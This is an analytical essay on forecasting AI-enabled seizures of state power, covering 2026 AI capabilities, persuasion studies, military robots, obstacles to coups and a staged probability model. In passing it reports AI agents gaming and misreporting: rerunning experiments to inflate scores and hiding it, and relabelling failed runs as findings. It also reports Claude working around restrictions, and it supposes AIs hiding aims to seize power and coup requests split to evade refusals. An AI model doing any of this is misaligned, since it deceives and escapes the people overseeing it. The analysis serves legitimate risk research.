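The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, dates from 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. So Anthropic is cooperating with an administration whose military still calls it a security risk.

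This kind of cooperation can increase friction as well as reduce it. Independent auditors would make it harder for an executive to build a secret loyalty into a model. They would offer less protection against the White House, because it oversees the arrangement. The commitments are also voluntary, so companies can withdraw from them. The accord is stronger evidence that the companies want good relations with the president than that they would help anyone take unlawful powers.

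Control within the companies may also be tightening. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), the seven co-founders will hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except electing most directors. A separate trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The founders can give away most of their wealth and keep their vote, but it lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

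Public shareholders will have too little voting power to force a chief executive's return. The founders will share power with one another and with the trust, so control will be less concentrated than if one person held it. But OpenAI's board also had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive in 2023. If the trust's directors dismissed a founder, the result might again depend on whether staff were willing to leave and whether Anthropic still needed them.

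## What AI systems can be relied on to do in 2026

An AI company can ignore a staff walkout, and a plotter can do without soldiers and officials, only if machines can do those people's work. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but even the best systems could not do a research group's routine work to the standard the group expects of its employees.

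### Mathematics and software

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximate computation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

Automatic checking makes even an unreliable system useful. If a model solves a problem half the time and a program can recognise a correct solution, four independent attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Developers can also reward correct answers automatically during training, which has driven the gains in mathematics and coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Success is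 also easy to check in some hacking, because an intruder can tell whether he got in, although each failed attempt may warn the defenders.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress on software tasks by the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for early 2026. The horizon therefore doubled roughly ten times in about four years.

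Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. The early rise in time horizons from 4 minutes to 40 was therefore a smaller achievement than the rise from 40 minutes to 6 hours.

The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a forum post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. Such errors could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon might be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The errors changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, though it could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

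### Research and office work

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article from the newsletter of computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, warns that success on narrow, checkable tests may not carry over to real research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. Each could use 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at similar training times the legitimate part of it achieved only 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

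The training data for two newer models probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the human method, but fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's own tests to work that requires judgement. One task was to design new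 evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

Ordinary office work is closer to what officials do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard.

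Data from inside the AI companies show that whether agents can be relied on depends on how often a user needs them to succeed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents finish, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

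The results are much worse at 80% reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolates from benchmarks to a horizon of 26.7 hours at that level. That is 133 times the real horizon he finds in OpenAI's own data and 177 times the one in Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. These ratios combine several uncertain estimates, and some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But even if the ratios were ten times too high, there would still be a large gap between benchmarks and real work.

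### Persuasion

Persuasion matters to anyone who needs voters or soldiers to go along with a plan. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in online text conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. In a separate experiment, AI added about 21 pence to the average charitable donation people made from a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

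AI seems to be more persuasive than human debaters because it writes more. It averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell which claims were false.

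Five to ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could contact again, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and a government would struggle to get that much attention from people who dislike it.

Covert influence looks weaker still. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), studied 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue, so a more intrusive one might persuade more, but users would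 be more likely to notice it.

A ruler who wants lasting support would therefore have to keep persuading people, and rivals with similar models could argue back. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could gain influence even if everyone had equal access, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A one-point shift in opinion on a policy could also decide a very close election, if it carried over into votes.

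The fading matters less for a coup, because officers need to believe only for a night that the plotters have won. But these experiments are poor evidence of how officers would respond. The participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, while an officer who picks the wrong side may go to prison. An officer can also phone a colleague before deciding.

### Whether a plotter could trust the machines

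Misleading reports from an AI system are more dangerous to a plotter than to an ordinary employer, because a plotter has to limit how many people know about the plan and can't freely ask specialists to check the system's work. In Epoch's research test, Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate the result. Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out. A plotter who asked such a system whether the loyalties he had hidden in an army's software would survive an update might get a confident answer and have no safe way to check it.

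Several developers also disclosed in 2026 that their agents had exceeded their instructions. In most of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent like that could expose a plot by breaking into a system that nobody had told it to touch. But this kind of disobedience gives the public little protection. Kwak Jong-geun disobeyed in Seoul because he thought the order was illegal, whereas an agent that ignores limits to finish a task might also ignore the legal limits on its user.

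Refusal would be a better safeguard, though if one model refuses, a plotter can download another. A rule like the one in Anthropic's constitution also depends on the model recognising what is going on. The model may refuse to help with an openly described coup but help with one that is split into many separate requests about transport, payroll and passwords.

If testers only ask a model directly for help with a coup, a high refusal rate will exaggerate how much protection refusals provide, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in use. A more useful test would split a plot among many agents, give each a plausible reason for its task and measure whether the whole plan still went ahead.

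A rule may slow a plotter down even if he can evade it. If he has to hide his purpose from his AI systems, they will plan with less information, much as secrecy left Yoon's special forces unprepared. This friction would largely disappear if he could train the models himself, so it protects less against heads of AI companies than against other plotters.

### Slow adoption, and how few tasks a plotter needs

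*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case that AI will change society slowly. It argues that once a capable model exists, companies still have to turn it into products, and organisations then have to change their procedures, rules and ways of working. This takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and production around it.

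Software development shows a similar delay, even though programmers adopted AI early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but raised the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

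The researchers attribute this to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights, shows how strong the limit is. Let X be the work AI supplies and H the human work at the next stage, both starting at 1:

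output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling X raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even an unlimited supply of AI work would add almost nothing beyond that unless people also did more work.

The usual reply is that a plotter needs success at a few tasks, not adoption across the economy. Simple probability supports this, because if every task in a plan must succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently, the plan's chance of success falls quickly as tasks are added.

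| Reliability per task | 3 tasks | 10 tasks | 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

A system that completes each task 80% of the time would almost certainly fail at a plan with thirty essential tasks but might carry out one with three. A plotter can also skip the human reviews that slow software releases. Skipping them saves time but lets errors through, as DOGE's contract-sorting tool suggests.

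Slow adoption of AI delays some routes to power more than others. A group that breaks into government networks or spreads false orders can use AI that no ministry has adopted. But nobody can take over an army's autonomous weapons until the army has bought them, so slow adoption delays that route directly. It also delays any plan to govern without civil servants, because machines would have to do thousands of different jobs.

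The table applies less to a ruler already in office, who can try again after a failure, as Chinese police could with facial recognition.

### How fast the gaps are closing

Some abilities improved within months. One forecaster, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, had expected the longest time horizon to rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of 2026. A month after that forecast, a new model had already reached about 12 hours. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch also dropped a chart-making task from its office tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

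AI is also speeding up its own development. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speedup.

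Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The estimate also relies partly on an index of benchmark scores, so it may reflect progress on checkable tasks more than progress on the office work that models still fail at.

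Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam draws nearly the opposite lesson from OpenAI's data, in which the length of real tasks that agents can do at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from benchmark trends.

The disagreement makes a large difference to forecasts. Suppose agents could reliably do 12 minutes of real work in October 2026. An eight-hour day is 40 times as long, or about 5.3 doublings away. Agents would reach it in mid-2028 if the figure doubled every four months, as benchmark horizons have, and in early 2032 if it doubled once a year. A forecaster looking ahead to 2030 should therefore expect technical underperformance to protect against a seizure for less than two years at the faster rate, and for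 the whole period at the slower one.

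## Which obstacles advanced AI would weaken

Technical underperformance shrinks roughly in step with improvements in AI. The other obstacles depend mostly on people, and AI would weaken them at different times, because replacing a soldier in Seoul would take a quite different machine from replacing a nurse in Myanmar or a contracts officer in Washington.

| Obstacle and cases | What it rests on | What AI would have to do | Position in late 2026 | What would strengthen it |
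|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' refusal (Seoul, Moscow) | Soldiers judge orders and fear punishment | Detain people and hold buildings | Machines carry supplies and kill, but do not make arrests | Rules that keep a person in control of weapons |
| Officials' delay (Seoul, DOGE) | Routine steps need someone's approval or knowledge | Approve requests and do the officials' work | Approval is easy, but most of the work is not | A second approver outside the chain of command |
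| Leaks (Seoul) | Big plans need many people | Do the planning and technical work | AI can do some of it | Records that leaders cannot erase |
| Uncertainty about who is winning (Moscow, Turkey) | Officers guess what other officers will do | Convince them, or confuse them | Fakes are easy, but their effect on officers is unknown | Secure channels between lawmakers and commanders |
| Workers' leverage (Myanmar, OpenAI) | Rulers and companies need labour | Do thousands of different jobs | AI can do a small part | Slower replacement of essential staff |
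| Rival elites (OpenAI, DOGE, China) | Rivals control troops, money or computers | Make rivals replaceable or overpower them | Governments can already replace an AI supplier | Similar AI in several hands |
| Error (Turkey, DOGE) | Plotters misjudge and systems fail | Advise well and work the first time | AI is unreliable on long tasks | Independent inspection of important systems |

### How far armies have automated

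Ukraine's army counts its ground robots' missions, so it offers good evidence of how far machines have replaced soldiers. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів* (Ганжа, 2026) gives 31,398 for October and reports that Ukraine uses more than 1,000 robots a day, some of which attack Russian positions autonomously.

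Fighting is harder for robots than carrying supplies. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated, though he thinks the next one might get through because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. Even an assault with no soldiers on the ground may involve many people, since crews can steer armed robots remotely.

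Machines that steer themselves still rely on human preparation. A Ukrainian robot drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, but troops had first scanned the route with a laser, and the crew watched for mines and Russian drones (Mukhina 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). A Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it, using a map that people had drawn (Amir 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). Plotters could also map a capital in advance, but the map would not show crowds and barricades that appeared on the night of the coup.

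Machines are also vulnerable. Ukraine claims that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. The claim may be inflated, because *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also gives a separate count by the Ukrainian General Staff of only 3,213 since 2022. Even so, a plotter who lost his robots would likewise need people willing to do their work.

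The United States is still organising its automated forces. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The planners want the command to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires legislation, but the planners wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

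Fully autonomous weapons are not yet widely used, although analysts note that Russia has used them in Ukraine and the United States has used them in Iran (Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*). AI that helps people choose targets is more common. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that American forces in Iran relied on Claude, inside a larger system called Maven, to assess intelligence and plan strikes.

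The 80,000 Hours profile cited a Metaculus forecast of a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. A Metaculus question from 2025 about when this will happen produced a similar estimate. Its 17 forecasters gave a 25% chance by late April 2029 and a 50% chance by May 2031, which implies about a third by the start of 2030. They also gave a 25% chance that it would not happen before July 2037.

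This forecast is hard to use, partly because a small group made it in 2025 and partly because people don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. One expert told Gulf News that even a landmine is autonomous in a sense. Russia and the United States are both in the G20, so anyone who accepts the reports from Ukraine and Iran could argue that the event has already happened. Either way, an army can field one such weapon many years before it has enough machines to occupy a capital, so forecasters should treat the Metaculus date as an early warning, not as the date when soldiers' refusal stops mattering.

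### Soldiers and officials

Yoon needed soldiers who could get through a barricaded building and carry lawmakers out alive. The machines fighting in Ukraine can kill people or frighten them away, but they don't do that kind of work. AI will therefore probably help a ruler who is willing to kill before it helps one who wants a quiet takeover. Killing works against a plotter who needs banks and ministries to open the next morning, and in Myanmar it turned a protest movement into a civil war.

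Soldiers' refusal to follow orders could become a weaker obstacle long before weapons can operate on their own. If crews steer weapons from a distance, a plotter needs fewer people and can choose them for their loyalty. The crews also won't see friends or cousins in the crowd, whereas some police officers in Belgrade thought they did.

AI that selects targets may have a similar effect. An analyst told Gulf News that American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran. One officer approving them all around the clock would have less than a minute and a half for each. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, asks how to make sure that people in this position use their own judgement instead of "providing a rubber stamp". General Kwak could refuse Yoon's order because he understood what it meant, but an officer who sees only coordinates and a recommendation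 may not realise that he has a reason to refuse.

Official delay is easiest to remove where it consists of a single approval, such as the permission Yoon's helicopters needed to fly. A well-meaning reformer might automate such approvals to speed up disaster response. Forecasters should watch for these changes because they attract less attention than new weapons.

Officials' knowledge is much harder to replace. In Epoch's tests, the best models could not do ordinary office work to an employer's standard. The US government lost track of thousands of USAID contracts after it got rid of the people who managed them. A plotter could therefore bypass officials on the night of a seizure and still need them a week later.

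### Leaks, confusion and error

The more people a plan requires, the more likely one of them is to reveal it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could let small groups carry out large projects without having to convince so many people that the work is acceptable. Forethought suggests that AI might one day develop weapons without human staff who could alert the authorities. In 2026 AI could write much of the code for such a project, but a secret weapons programme would still need factories, suppliers and a lot of electricity, all of which outsiders can notice.

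AI can also expose a plot. Unlike spoken conversations, a plotter's requests to an AI usually leave a record, which investigators may find years later. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she worries a government run largely by AI would be less transparent if its systems had no good way to blow the whistle. Giving them one would restore some of the risk that human staff now pose to plotters, but investigators would also have to deal with false alarms.

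Fake orders and broadcasts could make it harder to tell who is winning, which would help a small force that already holds its targets more than a plotter who still needs others to act. Rawlings's ten soldiers only needed the rest of Ghana's army to do nothing, and an officer who trusts none of the messages he receives will probably stay in barracks. But Yoon needed soldiers in the chamber within minutes, so doubts about which orders were real would have slowed him further. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by agreeing with commanders in advance on a secure way to announce a vote like the one in Seoul.

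AI advice could prevent the planning errors that ruined some past attempts. A competent adviser could have corrected Yoon's poor plan, but it might also have told him not to try, since every major party would oppose him. Good advice would improve some attempts and prevent others that were likely to fail. Both effects would raise the share of attempts that succeed, but only the first would increase the number of successful seizures. But a ruler who punishes bad news may not get good advice, because the people who set up his AI would be tempted to make it agree with him.

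### Workers and rivals

Labour gives ordinary people leverage because a ruler can imprison them but cannot take over their ability to work. AI would remove this leverage only if it could do the work in hospitals, on railways and in tax offices, and much of that work is physical. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots still need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

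It is uncertain when AI could replace all workers. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they put the 50% date for full automation of all occupations at 2116. They may have expected people to keep their jobs long after machines could do them, or they may have answered two similar questions inconsistently. The second date is more relevant to workers' leverage, because a nurse can strike until her hospital has replaced her. But the survey predates the AI progress of 2026, so both dates may be too late.

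Automation would also give some workers more leverage. A state that relied on AI would depend on the people who run its power stations and data centres, and a few thousand of them could stop more work than a million striking clerks. To prevent this, a ruler would probably pay them well, watch them closely or automate their jobs first.

Rival elites are easier to replace when their main asset is a product that others also sell. The Pentagon needed about seven months to move from Claude to other models. Rivals who have their own troops, money or data centres are harder to replace, and they can use AI too.

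### Whom the machines obey

If an army of machines obeyed one person without question, he would not have to convince thousands of soldiers that others would join him. But few people could take control of such an army alone, so some of the coordination problem would remain. A general would need engineers to change the software, and an executive would need officials to buy the machines. Each accomplice would have to consider whom the machines would obey after the coup.

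Forethought warns that a new ruler could replace even his loyal supporters with AI. Supporters can foresee this, so a minister asked to help a president gain sole control of the army has good reason to refuse or to tell someone else.

Accomplices could protect themselves by insisting that the machines act only when every accomplice agrees, but any one accomplice could then stop the coup. Plotters with loyal machines would therefore still need to coordinate, but among a handful of people before the coup rather than thousands during it. A small group can bargain in private, which makes agreement easier. But its members cannot enforce their promises in court, and whoever controls the next software update may be able to change whom the machines obey.

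A head of state needs less bargaining, because the military chain of command already leads to him. The outcome then depends on whether the machines obey the office or the person. When South Korea's Assembly suspended Yoon on 14 December 2024, the prime minister became acting president. Machines that obeyed the office would have taken orders from the prime minister from that day, while machines that obeyed Yoon personally could have kept guarding his residence. Forethought's imagined system, trained to follow both the law and the head of state, might do either. Obedience to the office is also an incomplete safeguard, because courts later sentenced the same prime minister for his own part in martial law, though the Supreme Court has ordered a new appeal hearing.

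In Singh's account, soldiers avoid fighting their colleagues and join the side that seems to be winning. Automated guards could have orders to keep fighting whatever a broadcast claimed, and Rawlings's ten soldiers would probably have failed against such guards. Automation may therefore make a seizure harder for outsiders and junior officers, but easier for whoever commands the guards. Singh says coups are not battles, but they would become more like battles if both sides had machines. The number of machines on each side would then matter more than what officers expected one another to do.

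A plotter may also distrust his own AI. Forethought expects obvious misalignment to make a coup less likely, but a plotter would not hesitate if the AI hid its aims, which is when distrust would be most justified. The coup might then succeed until the AI took power for itself. A forecaster would still have to count this as a successful seizure, though not as lasting control by the people who carried it out.

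The usual answer to the point about rivals is that a group with exclusive access to far better AI could hack other people's machines or outplan their owners. In late 2026, developers were probably too close together for any of them to have this advantage. But even with equal models, a group with a hundred times as many computers could run about a hundred times as many AI workers. Forethought thinks that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies.

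Speed might help plotters too. Forethought expects advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, so plotters could adjust their plans while their opponents were still making their first phone calls. But faster thinking does not speed up physical movement, such as a helicopter flight, so it would help most in an entirely digital attack, such as hacking weapons the army has already placed in the capital.

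Rivals also gain little from having AI if they all get it from the plotter. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex supplies the AI that advises a powerful government council. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict disaster and the plan to block it is quietly dropped. Citizens who consult their own AI advisers get arguments that the merger is in the national interest.

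In a coup, hundreds of officers might ask the same AI assistant whether an order was lawful and whether other units were obeying it. The company that ran the assistant could coordinate them behind whichever side it favoured by giving them all the same false answers. An officer shut in a barracks at night has few ways to check what is happening outside, though he could still phone a colleague. The deception would be much harder if officers used several assistants from different companies.

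### Power concentration without a coup

Power can become concentrated without anyone seizing it. In Hadshar's scenario, elections continue but a few oligarchs decide the important questions. The main cause is that AI makes it easier to turn money into labour. Today a billionaire who wants more work done has to find people with the right skills and persuade them to do it, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that AI would largely remove these limits, although a shortage of computing power could still slow the process. AI-powered organisations might then gain influence without robot armies, by making deals with other powerful groups and campaigning against their opponents.

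Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of argument to the state. Governments have practical reasons to look after their citizens because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI did the work and produced the revenue, those reasons would weaken, even if no official wanted to ignore the public. Kulveit and colleagues worry about humanity as a whole losing influence, possibly to systems that nobody controls. Their argument therefore supports a forecast of power concentration only if a few people remain in charge of the AI.

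Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes that depend on people's work. A complete general strike would threaten all of that 80%. If AI companies later provided 70% of the revenue, the same strike would threaten at most 30%. People would still have the vote, but they would have less to bargain with if the government stopped respecting elections.

The obstacles that defeated Yoon arise only when people have a specific act to resist. Kwak refused a particular order, and lawmakers climbed fences because they had just heard the president declare martial law. A ministry that buys better software or a party that uses AI to choose candidates gives nobody an unlawful order to refuse. Leaks do little damage to plans that are legal and mostly public. Rival elites may support each step, because the ministry saves money and the party wins elections.

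Workers' leverage would not stop this process either, unless they used it early. Their jobs would disappear gradually, and those who lost work in any one year might be too few to force a change. 80,000 Hours argues that if nearly all jobs eventually disappeared, strikes would lose their effect because people would have no valuable labour to withhold.

Slow adoption is an exception. It delays gradual concentration of power, because a country can come to depend on AI workers only as fast as employers put them to work. A coup that relies on hacking is less affected, because hackers don't have to wait for ministries to buy AI. A forecaster who expects adoption to take decades should therefore lower the probability of gradual concentration by 2040 more than the probability of such a coup. Gradual change also gives voters several elections to respond.

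Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raised the objection that much of this is familiar. Rich companies already influence politics, and industrialisation gave factory owners great wealth without leaving a handful of people in charge of everything. Hadshar replied that AI might eventually do most or all human work, which no earlier technology could. The argument therefore depends heavily on a prediction about how much work AI will take over.

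Votes may also matter more than the argument implies. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies compete for their support. Norway has remained democratic with large oil revenues, which suggests that a country with strong institutions can keep control of wealth that few of its people produce. These comparisons are only partly reassuring, because Norway still needs its citizens' labour, and retired people have children and grandchildren who work.

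Finally, voters could lose influence without a very small group gaining control. Hadshar accepts that power might pass to a fairly broad set of organisations. One country or company could in theory outgrow the rest of the world combined, but 80,000 Hours notes that it would have to start with more than half of the world's output and stop others from getting the technology. Without such a lead, the last step to extreme concentration might still require a coup, which would again face some of the usual obstacles.

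### Friction added on purpose

Governments can also create obstacles deliberately. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that AI systems follow the law. A forecaster should count only safeguards that already exist or probably will by the forecast's end date, and consider who could remove them.

Buying military machines from several suppliers should lower the forecast for a seizure by an AI company, because a secret loyalty built in by one supplier would reach only part of the army. It lowers the forecast much less for a seizure by a president who can command every machine, whoever made it. Even against a company, the benefit could disappear if one piece of software coordinated all the machines. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command might encourage this by bringing many drone programmes together,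 but its approved mission is mostly to build and sustain unmanned forces, so its commander may not direct them in a crisis.

Joint authorisation would require more than one person to approve the use of armed machines. If Yoon had needed the Assembly speaker's approval to use them in Seoul, they would have been useless to him. But armies have to act fast in war, so they will want an exception for emergencies. Rulers can invent or provoke emergencies, as an appeals court found Yoon had tried to do. A rule that covered only operations against a country's own parliament and courts would hardly slow an army in wartime, so it would need no emergency exception.

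AI that follows the law would help most against orders that are plainly illegal. Until the Assembly voted, an AI system deployed outside the building might have been no better able than the soldiers to tell whether martial law was valid. Its designers could settle part of that question in advance by forbidding it ever to obstruct a legislature. But such a system would not have stopped Xi from abolishing term limits, because he did so by changing the law, and it would not stop a gradual concentration of power that breaks no law.

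Some governments already require human involvement in the use of force. France bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows partly autonomous ones, while the United States asks for "appropriate levels" of human judgement, according to Gulf News. Such rules leave people able to refuse, but they should lower forecasts of a power seizure only if those people have enough time and information to understand what they are approving.

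Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it expects others to last longer, such as contract terms that the technology itself enforces. It also suggests that leaders may think of seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. If so, much of the benefit of safeguards will come from leaders never trying, and a forecaster who looks only at failed coups will underestimate that benefit.

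A safeguard against one group seizing power can make it easier for another group to do so. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might make a seizure harder for an executive but easier for an official. A forecaster who lowers the estimated risk from companies because of new oversight should therefore consider raising the estimated risk from heads of state.

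## Turning the evidence into a number

To build these obstacles into a forecast, a forecaster can split an AI-enabled seizure into five stages and estimate a probability for each.

| Stage | What has to happen | Friction that could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can do work that once needed many people | Technical underperformance |
| Attempt | Someone with access to the AI tries to take control of a state | Doubt that others will go along |
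| Compliance | Insiders such as soldiers, officials and engineers obey or stand aside | Coordination failure and elite disunity |
| Failure of rivals | Legislators, judges, other companies and foreign governments do not block the seizure | Elite disunity |
| Failure of the public | Protests and strikes do not reverse it | Mass resistance |

Each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having happened. The compliance estimate, for example, is the chance that insiders obey once capable AI exists and someone has decided to act. That person has probably chosen a moment when obedience looked likely, which is the same selection effect as in the coup data.

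The last stage needs a time limit. Myanmar's coup succeeded under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule just as most private banks were closing. A one-year limit would give strikes more time to work.

### Why multiplying averages gives too low a forecast

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each stage has a 60% chance and the stages are independent, so that the outcome of one gives no information about the others. The chance of a successful seizure is then:

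0.6⁵ = 0.078, or about 8%

Now suppose that the stages share a hidden cause. There is a 30% chance that AI turns out to be very strong, and then each stage has a 95% chance. Otherwise each has a 45% chance. The average for each stage is still 60% (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45), but the chance that all five happen is:

0.3 × 0.95⁵ + 0.7 × 0.45⁵ = 0.232 + 0.013 = 0.245, or about 25%

The hidden cause triples the forecast without making any stage more likely on its own. If the four stages after capability are independent, they cut a 60% chance to 8%, a discount factor of 0.13. With the hidden cause, they cut it to 25%, a factor of 0.41. A forecaster who treats these frictions as independent therefore discounts far too much.

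Each completed stage is evidence that AI is very strong, which makes the next stage more likely.

| Stage | Average chance | Chance once the earlier stages have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 60% | 60% |
| Attempt | 60% | 69% |
| Compliance | 60% | 78% |
| Failure of rivals | 60% | 85% |
| Failure of the public | 60% | 90% |

Multiplying the right-hand column gives 25%. Forecasters can therefore multiply the stages, as long as they estimate each probability assuming the earlier stages have already happened.

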